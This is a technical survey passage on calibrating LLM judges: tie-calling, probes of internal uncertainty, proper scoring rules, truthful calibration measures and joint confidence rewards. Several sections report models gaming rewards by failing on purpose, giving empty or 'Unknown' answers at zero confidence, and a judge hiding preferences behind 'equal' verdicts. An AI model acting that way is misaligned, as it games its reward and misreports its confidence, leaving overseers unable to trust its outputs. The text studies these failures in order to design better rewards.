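Judges vary widely in how often they call a tie. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries in each pair had similar lengths, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. When the judges could answer "equal", DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never did, while GPT-5-mini did in 17% of its verdicts. Placing the article before the summaries instead of after them raised GPT-5-mini's rate to 26%.

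DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever chose "equal" when it could, even though its preference often depended on the order of the two summaries. When it had to pick a winner and the article came first, swapping the summaries reversed its preference on 53% of pairs. When "equal" was available, the swap reversed its preference on 70%. Its definite verdicts were overclaims in most of these comparisons.

When the judges wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the summaries on each of consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, they answered "equal" in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the position of the article. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%.

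Some of these ties were honest, since the summaries really were similar. But at least one judge was withholding a preference. With the article first, GPT-5-mini answered "equal" in both orders in 66.9% of comparisons. When it couldn't answer "equal", it picked the same winner in both orders in 73.3%. At most 33.1 points of that 73.3% can come from comparisons it hadn't called equal in both orders. So in at least 40.2% of all comparisons, it answered "equal" in both orders but picked a consistent winner when it had to choose.

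GPT-5-mini consistently favoured one summary in at least 60% of the comparisons it had called equal. A judge picking at random would do so at most half the time. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell whether these hidden preferences were correct or came from an irrelevant bias.

Training can also stop a judge from abstaining. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) used a private auditing task with two valid verdicts and the option to abstain. Before any training on the task, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on about a quarter of 2,634 cases. After training on cases with human-verified verdicts, it never abstained. This training taught the model to imitate correct answers rather than rewarding it for them, and it included no examples in which abstaining was correct.

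A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluation counts refusals. Rao and Callison-Burch let their judges answer "cannot assess" and left those replies out of the accuracy figures. An honest refusal then doesn't count as an error, but a judge could also raise its accuracy by skipping hard cases.

### Does a correction carry over to another task?

Correcting a judge's stated confidence takes labelled cases, which a user may not have for every task. Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction learned on one task works on another. They tried every such transfer among eight tasks for each of eight judges, 448 in all.

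When Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction to a judge's confidence on one task and applied it to another, the result depended heavily on the type of correction. Platt scaling, which can stretch or compress confidence and also shift it up or down, made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which only moves confidence towards or away from 0.5, made it worse in 13%. When the temperature was fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task, the figure was 9%, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference may be due to chance.

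Platt scaling probably failed more often because it can learn the first task's success rate. In about a fifth of the fits, it compressed the judge's confidence so far that every answer got almost the same number. This again amounts to reporting the base rate for every answer, which is wrong when the new task is easier or harder than the first.

A correction fitted on another task may harm stronger judges more, because their original confidence estimates are better. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 answers from the new task improved the score by the same amount. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one judge and 40 answers per task.

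### Reading uncertainty from inside the judge

A judge's internal state might contain better information about its uncertainty than the confidence it reports. Radharapu and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the probability that a verdict is right from the numbers inside the model as it finishes its reply. They fitted one probe for each judge on verdicts known to be right or wrong, choosing the formula with the lowest Brier score.

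The six Llama and Qwen judges overstated their confidence on JudgeBench's hard comparisons, where the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for stated confidence and 0.09 for the probes. On the easier RewardBench, the average ECE was 0.04 for stated confidence and 0.13 for the probes, because the probes' confidence estimates were too low.

The probes were only slightly better than the judges' stated confidence at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5. On JudgeBench, the average AUROC over seven judges was 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.62 for the probes. So the probes mostly improved calibration, which a user can often do more easily by correcting the stated confidence.

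The VERA study found more information about whether a verdict was correct that was present in the judge's internal state but missing from its stated confidence. Its method compares the model's internal state just before a verdict with its average state before correct and incorrect verdicts of the same kind. For two Qwen models not trained on the task, this predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83 across two judging tasks, compared with 0.57 to 0.65 for stated confidence. The studies may differ because Radharapu and colleagues had their judges reason and express their uncertainty before the verdict, which may bring out some of this information, while the VERA judges gave a one-word verdict straight away.

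After the model was trained on verified verdicts, the probability it assigned to its own verdict was about as informative as VERA's internal measure. The confidence it stated when asked was still close to guessing on the public test, with an AUROC of 0.53. The judge's output probabilities therefore reflected its uncertainty, but its stated confidence did not.

VERA's measure also loses some accuracy on new tasks. When Xu and colleagues built it from one dataset and applied it to five others, its average AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 when they rebuilt it with labels from each new task. Like linear probes, it also needs access to the model's internal state, which users of most commercial judges don't have.

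## What kind of reward makes the true belief the best report?

The right-or-wrong reward ignores a judge's stated confidence, and the linear reward encourages the judge to exaggerate it. A strictly proper scoring rule avoids both problems because reporting anything other than its true belief lowers the judge's average reward. The rule must work this way for every possible belief, so the developer doesn't need to know what the judge believes.

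### A short proof for the Brier score

If the judge reports r as the probability that B is better, the Brier penalty is (1 − r)² when B is better and r² when A is. For a judge that believes B is better with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The judge can't change the second term, because it depends only on the belief. The first term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

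In the running example, p is 0.7, so an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, the value of the second term. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

Under the Brier score, unlike the linear reward, the expected benefit of raising the report shrinks and the expected harm grows as the report approaches certainty. If r is the reported probability that B is better, raising r slightly reduces the penalty by 2(1 − r) per unit if B is better and increases it by 2r per unit if A is. For a judge that believes B is better with probability 0.7, the two balance at a report of 0.7, where the expected reduction is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the expected increase is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. At a report of 0.8, the expected reduction is only 0.28 and the expected increase is 0.48.

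### The log and spherical scores

Under the log score, the judge's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The reward is 0 if the judge reports certainty and is right, and it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. If the judge believes a claim is true with probability p and reports r, its expected reward is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this in r is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the only peak is at r = p.

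The spherical score is the probability given to what happened, divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. The belief can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), and the report as an arrow of length 1 in the direction of (r, 1 − r). The expected score is the length of the first arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is highest when they point the same way, which happens only when r = p.

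The table shows how much a judge with a belief of 0.7 loses on average by misreporting.

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.090 | unlimited | 0.062 |

The penalties can be compared only within a column, because multiplying a proper rule by any positive number leaves it proper. Under the log score, the penalty for overclaiming at 0.99 is more than nine times the penalty for hedging at 0.5. The ratio is about two for the Brier score and close to one for the spherical score.

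Some fact-checking allows three or more possible verdicts. In such cases, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes, the log score is the only proper rule whose reward does not depend on how the judge divided its probability among the wrong verdicts.

Judges usually write their confidence as a whole percentage or a single digit, so they can't always report their exact belief. Under the Brier score, the best report is the one nearest their belief, because the avoidable part of the penalty is the squared distance between the two. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for question-answering models. The model assigns a probability to each percentage it might write, and the training penalty is the average of the percentages' Brier scores, weighted by those probabilities. The model does best by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to its chance of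 being right.

Other proper rules don't always favor the nearest value. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best report is either the nearest allowed value above the belief or the nearest one below it. If a judge with a belief of 0.75 could report only 0.5 or 0.95, the Brier score would favor 0.95. The log score would favor 0.5, although 0.95 is closer, because it penalizes confident errors so heavily.

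### One curve behind every proper rule

Every proper rule comes from a curve that shows an honest judge's expected reward at each belief p. If the reward is the negative of the Brier score, the curve is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5.

The rewards for a report of 0.7 are the heights at each end of the line that touches the curve at 0.7. The curve has a height of −0.21 and a slope of 0.4 there, so the reward is −0.09 if B is better (the right end) and −0.49 if A is better (the left end). These are the Brier penalties with a minus sign.

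The same line gives the expected reward of a judge that reports 0.7 while believing something else. If the judge believes 0.5, its expected reward is the line's height at 0.5, which is −0.29. An honest report would give it the curve's height there, −0.25. A strictly convex curve (one that bends upwards everywhere) lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so misreporting always lowers the judge's expected reward. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* credits Savage in 1971 with the result that every strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule and every strictly proper rule has such a curve. Gneiting and Raftery give a more general version.

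The right-or-wrong reward has a V-shaped curve. A judge that is certain of either answer expects 1, and a judge with no idea expects 0.5. Both arms of the V are straight, so the tangent at 0.7 is also the tangent at 0.99, and the two reports earn the same. The reward is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

A small misreport lowers the judge's expected score by an amount that depends on how sharply the curve bends at the judge's belief. The loss is about half the curvature (the second derivative) times the square of the misreport. For the Brier score, the curvature is 2 everywhere, so a misreport of 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01 at any belief. For the log score, the curvature is 4 at a belief of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. For the spherical score, it falls from 2.8 to about 1 over the same range. A developer who needs judges to distinguish 99% from 99.9% therefore has a good reason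 to use the log score.

The curvature can also differ between low and high confidence. One of the rules that Tan and colleagues tested, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 0.7, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier score, both would lower it by 0.04.

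### Why a proper score charges the base-rate judge

In the earlier example of three judges, the discerning judge got a better Brier score than the base-rate judge, whose ECE was perfect. Because the curve is convex, any strictly proper rule would reward the discerning judge's resolution.

We can sort a judge's verdicts into groups that share the same stated confidence. The average reward in a group is what the judge would have received by stating the group's actual accuracy, minus a penalty for stating a different number. This penalty measures miscalibration. The rest of the judge's reward is the average height of the curve at the groups' accuracies. Because the curve bends upwards, this average is higher than the curve's height at the overall accuracy, and the difference is the reward for resolution. Murphy's 1973 decomposition is this calculation for the Brier score.

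Resolution adds 0.06 to the discerning judge's expected reward under the Brier score and 0.195 under the log score. It adds nothing under the right-or-wrong reward, because the V-shaped curve of expected reward is straight between 0.5 and 1.

### Can a calibration measure reward honesty?

A dishonest forecaster can also exploit calibration measures other than ECE. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty, or close to it, by reporting them. The paper found that almost all existing measures were far from truthful.

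Their example repeats a block of three events: a fair coin flip, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.013 on average. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the coin, but waits to see how it lands before reporting the other two. After heads, it reports 0.5 for the impossible event, and after tails, it reports 0.5 for the certain one. Exactly half of the events it puts at 0.5 then happen, so its ECE is zero. But its Brier score is 0.167, double the honest forecaster's 0.083.

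By definition, a proper scoring rule gives a judge its best expected score when it reports its true belief, but the score alone can't measure calibration. A 50% forecast of heads for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and still gets a Brier penalty of 0.25.

A judge that grades a whole batch before seeing any outcomes can't use the coin trick, but it can report its average confidence for every item. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that this never raises the error on earlier calibration measures, whatever the outcomes. It also gives an example in which always reporting slightly more than 0.5, which is miscalibrated, gets a lower ECE than reporting truthfully.

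As in the earlier ECE example, the flat report benefits because chance deviations partly cancel out within one large bin. Hartline and colleagues remove this advantage with a measure that splits the reports in two at a random boundary. It totals the differences between reports and outcomes on each side, squares each total, and divides the sum of the squares by the square of the number of cases. It then averages the result over all boundaries. If outcomes are independent, chance contributes the same expected amount however the reports are divided, so the judge gains nothing by lumping cases together.

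Suppose a judge sees 100 cases drawn at random, and its chance of being right is 0.7 in half of all such cases and 0.9 in the rest. On this measure, honest reports have an expected error of 0.0015, compared with 0.0016 for reporting 0.8 every time. This small gap shrinks as the batch grows, because reporting 0.8 every time is also calibrated, and a calibration measure should approach zero for any calibrated judge. The expected Brier scores, by contrast, are 0.15 and 0.16 for a batch of any size. A truthful calibration measure is therefore safe for evaluation, but as a training reward it would do little to encourage resolution.

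In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that untruthful measures can also mislead evaluators when nobody is trying to cheat. They compared versions of an image classifier using the usual calibration error for confidence in the chosen label. When they changed the number of bins from 2,000 to 5, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed. With truthful measures, the relationship stayed the same.

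They also point out that any model that states confidence in an answer it has chosen itself can lower its measured error by choosing a worse answer, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right is more predictable than one with a 50% chance. To correct this, they add a small penalty for wrong answers.

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that U-Calibration, a measure designed to guarantee good results for anyone who acts on the forecasts, gives forecasters a reason to hedge by exaggerating their uncertainty.

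Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no perfectly truthful measure can also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. For example, after a very unlikely run of tails, a forecaster can make its record look calibrated again by reporting 0.5 for events that are sure to happen. Such runs are so rare that the impossibility hardly matters in practice. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

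### How little honesty can pay

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the honest report a higher expected reward than any other report, but the difference may be tiny. A judge that believes a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true but reports 0.5 adds only 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty.

On a single comparison, luck matters far more than the honest report's average advantage. If B is better, an honest report of 0.6 beats a report of 0.5 by 0.09, and if A is better, it loses by 0.11. It takes about 100 comparisons for the honest report's average advantage to equal its standard error, and nearly 400 for it to be twice as large. Multiplying the reward doesn't help, because it increases the advantage and the standard error by the same factor.

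Group-relative training scores all the sampled replies about one pair against the same correct verdict. If the judge's belief of 0.6 is accurate, a reply that reports 0.5 scores higher than one that reports 0.6 on 40% of such pairs. The judge can learn to report 0.6 only because training averages over many similar pairs.

### Paying a judge to check

A judge can often improve its belief by checking, for instance by redoing a calculation. Suppose its belief starts at 0.5 and careful checking would move it to 0.6 or 0.4. Checking then lowers the expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.24. If the developer also penalizes long reasoning, and the penalty for the extra reasoning is more than 0.01, the judge does better by reporting 0.5 without checking, which is honest but not useful.

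In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the proper rule that most rewards checking when scores must stay within a range of 1. Under the rule they find, the judge's expected score is a V-shaped function of its belief, lowest at the prior, the belief it would hold without checking. If the prior is 0.5, this rule is the right-or-wrong reward with half credit for reporting 0.5. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 then raises the expected score by 0.1, ten times as much as under the Brier score.

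The right-or-wrong reward loses this advantage when one verdict is much more common. Suppose a judge grades answers of which 80% are correct, and checking would move its belief that an answer is correct to 0.95 or 0.65 with equal probability. "Correct" is the more likely verdict either way, so checking never changes the verdict and doesn't raise the judge's expected reward.

The V-shaped rule for this prior can pay 0.25 for a report above 0.8 if the answer is correct, charge 1 if it is wrong, and pay 0 for any other report. Without checking, the judge expects 0 whatever it reports. After a check that raises its belief to 0.95, it expects 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.1875. This happens half the time, so checking is worth about 0.094. (The rule works like an offer to abstain with a threshold of 0.8, and other proper rules combine many such offers.)

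| Reward | Gain from checking: 0.5 becomes 0.6 or 0.4 | Gain from checking: 0.8 becomes 0.95 or 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.023 |
| V-shaped at the prior | 0.10 | 0.094 |

The V-shaped rule gives a strong incentive to check but doesn't elicit the exact belief, because all reports on the same side of the prior get the same reward. Li, Hartline and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule fixes this while barely weakening the incentive. For a prior of 0.5, a developer could give the right-or-wrong reward 90% of the weight and the Brier score 10%. A judge whose belief moved to 0.6 after checking would then gain 0.091, and its true belief would be the only best report. But giving the Brier score so little weight also shrinks the penalty for misstating confidence, so a judge that believes 0.6 and reports 0.99 would lose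 just 0.015, compared with 0.152 under the Brier score alone.

The developer also needs to know the prior, because without it no fixed rule can guarantee much. The paper proves that the Brier score's worst case is within a factor of 32 of the best possible guarantee, a rather loose bound.

The paper's motivating application was students grading each other's work with a rubric, which is close to what some AI judges do. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, each true half the time, and one careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each criterion. If the reward is the average right-or-wrong score over all ten, reading raises the judge's expected reward by 0.05. If the judge instead chooses one criterion to be scored on, reading raises it by about 0.33, because there is a 65% chance of settling at least one. This assumes that the judge reads either the whole answer or none of it. If it could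 check criteria separately, letting it choose would give it a reason to check only the easiest.

*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who chooses how much effort to make. The expert must report the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The expert starts with no idea of the coin's bias, p, and can flip it today as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. After n flips, one more raises the expected score by roughly p(1 − p) times the curvature, divided by 2n². The expert stops when this gain falls below the cost of a flip, so more curvature leads to more flips.

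To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scaled them so that an expert who knew the bias would earn 1 on average and one who never flipped would earn 0. When flips cost little, the expert's average error is about 3% above the lowest possible under the log score, 10% under the Brier score and 17% under the spherical score. If large errors matter far more than small ones, the Brier score and then the spherical score perform best.

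The expert's error is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the reward, so halving the error requires 16 times the reward. Switching from the spherical score to the log score reduces the error as much as raising the reward by about 70%. These results assume ideal forecasters who weigh every cost against the expected score, and neither study tested AI judges.

### What propriety assumes

The proofs assume that the judge maximizes its expected score, which human experts may not do. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the Brier score keeps people honest only if they are neutral towards risk and value the payment equally whichever outcome occurs. Suppose an expert is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty, and their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. If their belief is 0.7, they would do best by reporting about 0.65. Some experiments remove the need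 for risk neutrality by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that these scoring rules implicitly assume an expert who maximizes their average score. Reinforcement learning fits this assumption better than people do, because it trains a model to get a high average reward. But some versions of group-relative training rescale the rewards within each group, so they may no longer maximize the average score.

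The reward also requires an observed outcome, which in practice is a label, so the judge's best report is the probability of the label. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a judge that gives B a 0.7 probability of being better should expect the label to be B with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The Brier score then favors a report of 0.66, the judge's honest probability for the label, over 0.7, its probability that B is better.

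The report must not affect the outcome either. If a person who reads "B, probability 0.99" becomes more likely to label B as the better answer, the judge can raise its score by overclaiming.

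## Can one reward pay for both a correct verdict and honest confidence?

Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't choose whether it rains, a model that answers a question and then states its confidence also chooses the answer, so it can make sure the answer is wrong.

Suppose the only reward is a Brier score on the stated confidence. A model that is 70% sure of its best answer has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports honestly. If it writes gibberish and states a confidence of 0, the answer is wrong and the penalty is 0. Even at 99% sure, an honest attempt has an expected penalty of 0.0099, so gibberish still scores better. This is deliberate failure, in which a model gives an answer that is sure to be wrong, with confidence near zero, because the reward favors it.

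Models rewarded only for accurate confidence can learn to give wrong answers and report no confidence in them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a question-answering model with 63% accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model on four sets of questions with either the Brier score or the log score alone, and its accuracy never exceeded 0.03%.

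One remedy is to apply the confidence reward only to the part of the reply that comes after the answer. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed at 62%, but the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5).

### Adding a bonus for being right

The joint reward that Damani and colleagues propose is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. They call training with it RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the stated confidence is c, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². When the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

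p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero when the model reports c = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so reporting c = p is best whichever answer the model gives. An honest model's expected reward is p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Deliberate failure earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

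For a judge that believes B is better with probability 0.7, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Reply | Expected joint reward |
|---|---|
| "B, confidence 0.7" | 0.49 |
| "B, confidence 0.5" | 0.45 |
| "B, confidence 0.99" | 0.41 |
| "A, confidence 0.3" | 0.09 |
| a reply sure to be marked wrong, confidence 0 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues prove the same for other proper penalties, provided the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. At every confidence level, the bonus must be at least the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. With the Brier penalty, this difference is largest at a confidence of 0, where the penalty is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. With the log score, the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough.

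### Results on questions and maths

Damani and colleagues tested the joint reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 15,000 maths problems and another on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third. Each model reasoned, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and stated its confidence. For comparison, they also trained models with the right-or-wrong reward.

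| Training and test | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, joint | ECE, right-or-wrong | ECE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, tested on maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On familiar kinds of questions, the joint reward improved calibration a lot and barely reduced accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error.

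The comparison slightly favours the jointly trained model, because the right-or-wrong model wasn't trained to state a confidence. But the reward seems to matter more than practice in discussing uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the right-or-wrong model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The jointly trained model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

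The calibration carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. The model trained on HotpotQA answered 12% of SimpleQA questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.34, so it was far too confident. On a common-sense test, it answered 91% correctly, with an ECE of 0.30, and with accuracy that high, the error must be mostly underconfidence. Its confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middling level that suited its training questions, about 44% of which it answered correctly.

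On the new datasets, the model also gave different answers to the same question when sampled repeatedly, and its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1. A judge with this fault might give verdict A with confidence 0.7 in one sample and verdict B with confidence 0.7 in the next.

A separate model trained only to estimate confidence is a serious alternative to the joint reward. On maths, it had the same ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, it did slightly worse on HotpotQA, and it requires training and running a second model of the same size.

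The joint reward also worked on two other models, but less well on the newer one. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. None of these models were trained as judges.

### Which rewards never favor deliberate failure?

Tan and colleagues answer this question for every reward that depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is correct. A correct answer with confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). They require that no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, and that an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises.

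The second requirement matters even if a model can't gain by failing every time. Suppose a model that reports its confidence honestly would get a higher expected reward with a 40% chance of being right than with an 80% chance. A model with an 80% chance could then raise its expected reward by writing gibberish half the time and always reporting 40% confidence.

Their theorem reduces the second requirement to one comparison. An honest model with chance p of being right expects a reward of p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), where f(p) and g(p) are the rewards for being right and wrong at confidence p. As p rises, the expected reward changes for two reasons: the model is right more often, and it reports a higher confidence. For a small change in p, the second effect is zero, because under a proper rule the honest report already maximizes the expected reward. The slope is therefore f(p) − g(p).

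Under any proper rule, the reward for a correct answer, f, never falls as stated confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer, g, never rises. The gap f − g is therefore smallest when confidence is near zero. If a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there, it does so at every confidence level, so a better chance of being correct never lowers the expected reward.

| Reward | Correct, confidence near 0 | Wrong, confidence near 0 | Can deliberate failure pay? |
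|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | no |
| The same, minus the Brier penalty | 0 | 0 | no |
| The same, minus twice the Brier penalty | −1 | 0 | yes, below a belief of 0.5 |
| The same, plus the log score | unlimited loss | 0 | yes, below about 0.65 |
| Brier penalty alone | −1 | 0 | yes, at any belief short of certainty |

The reward of Damani and colleagues gives the Brier penalty the largest weight it can have without favoring deliberate failure. With any larger weight, a model whose chance of success, p, is low enough earns more by failing on purpose. With a weight of 2, for example, a model that tries to succeed and reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. Failing on purpose and reporting zero confidence earns 0.

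Tan and colleagues also show that every reward passing the test is a weighted mix of offers to abstain at different thresholds, plus a constant for a correct answer and an equal or smaller constant for a wrong answer.

### Failing on the hard questions

Tan and colleagues then used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, again to answer questions. They used two sets of maths problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant sources removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

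| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, both sources | HotpotQA, one missing | HotpotQA, both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 67.4 | 42.4 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Minus the Brier penalty | 66.8 | 40.6 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Minus twice the Brier penalty | 67.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Plus the log score | 63.4 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The single Brier penalty reduced accuracy little or not at all. With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct HotpotQA answers when both sources were present and more than half when both were missing, so it gave up mainly where it was least likely to succeed. The log version reduced accuracy more, as expected from its higher threshold. On DeepMath, both rewards led the model to stop solving problems altogether, and some of its replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

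But models don't always learn to fail deliberately when the reward favors it. On the hardest third of BigMath, right-or-wrong training reached only 32% accuracy, so an honest model's confidence would be below the 0.5 threshold on many of these problems. Training with the doubled penalty still reached 32%. Damani and colleagues had a similar result when they added the log score to the right-or-wrong reward. Their HotpotQA model kept 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07.

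In a toy task, however, training with the same log reward collapsed. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It learned to answer "−1", which isn't one of the options, with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, while the Brier version predicted 34% of draws correctly. The prompt had told the model that it could answer "−1" if it was really unsure, which may have made it easier for the model to learn this response. A judge's prompt that offers "unclear" provides a similar option.

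A model that fails deliberately can look very well calibrated. On the modified HotpotQA, the log version had an ECE of 0.02, an AUROC of 0.97 and a Brier score of 0.04, all better than the single Brier version's 0.06, 0.75 and 0.20. But the log version answered only 9.5% of questions correctly, against 41.7% for the single Brier version. The average joint reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, sensibly ranks the single Brier version higher, at 0.21 against 0.05.

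The log score can be made safe by limiting how close confidence can get to zero and giving the score less weight. Tan and colleagues converted the model's whole-number percentages to values between about 0.005 and 0.995 and multiplied the log score by about 0.19. With these changes, accuracy was close to that of right-or-wrong training on all four question sets.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

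Many rewards pass the test for deliberate failure, but they differ in how leniently they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered eight of them. The right-or-wrong reward comes first, followed by rewards that are more lenient towards overconfidence, then the single Brier version, and then rewards that are more lenient towards underconfidence, ending with the hybrid of the Brier and log scores.

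The trained models roughly followed this order. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points with the right-or-wrong reward, 18 with the next reward in the order, 2 with the single Brier version and less than 1 with the hybrid. On ordinary HotpotQA, every model was still overconfident, by 11 to 33 points. The order was less reliable in the middle, where the differences were small.

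Most of the right-or-wrong model's overconfidence seems to predate reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model stated an average confidence of about 95% on BigMath but answered only 25% of the problems correctly. Afterwards, it stated 99% and answered 67% correctly. This fits a reward that ignores stated confidence and so doesn't correct overconfidence.

A small average error can also hide larger ones. The single Brier model had an ECE of only 0.02 on BigMath as a whole. But it hedged on the easiest third of problems, where it was right 95% of the time and stated 86% confidence on average, and overclaimed on the hardest third, where it was right 31% of the time and stated 50%. These errors mostly cancelled out when the problems were pooled.

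Passing the test doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. The hybrid passes, but the model trained with it solved only 26% of DeepMath problems, compared with 42% for right-or-wrong training. This may be because the hybrid gives little extra reward for improvement when accuracy is low. The slope of the expected reward, f(p) − g(p), measures how quickly that reward rises with the chance of success. At a chance of 0.2, close to the model's starting accuracy of about 16% on DeepMath, the slope is 1 for the right-or-wrong reward, 0.4 for the single Brier version and 0.22 for the hybrid.

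### A judge with two options

These formulas also apply to a judge that picks A or B and states its confidence. The results below are derived from them, and no one has yet reported these results from an experiment.

If the judge must choose A or B, it can't be certain of failing on purpose, because it doesn't know which verdict is wrong. The worst it can do is pick the verdict it thinks is less likely to be correct. The Brier score alone doesn't discourage this. If the judge thinks B has a 70% chance of being correct, "B, 0.7" and "A, 0.3" both have an expected penalty of 0.21. Adding any bonus for a correct verdict makes B the better choice.

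The danger is a third reply, such as "unclear, confidence 0", that the grader always marks wrong and that earns 0 under all the joint rewards. The table compares it with an honest verdict for the likelier option.

| Belief in the likelier option | Minus the Brier penalty | Minus twice the Brier penalty | Plus the log score | "Unclear, confidence 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
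| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
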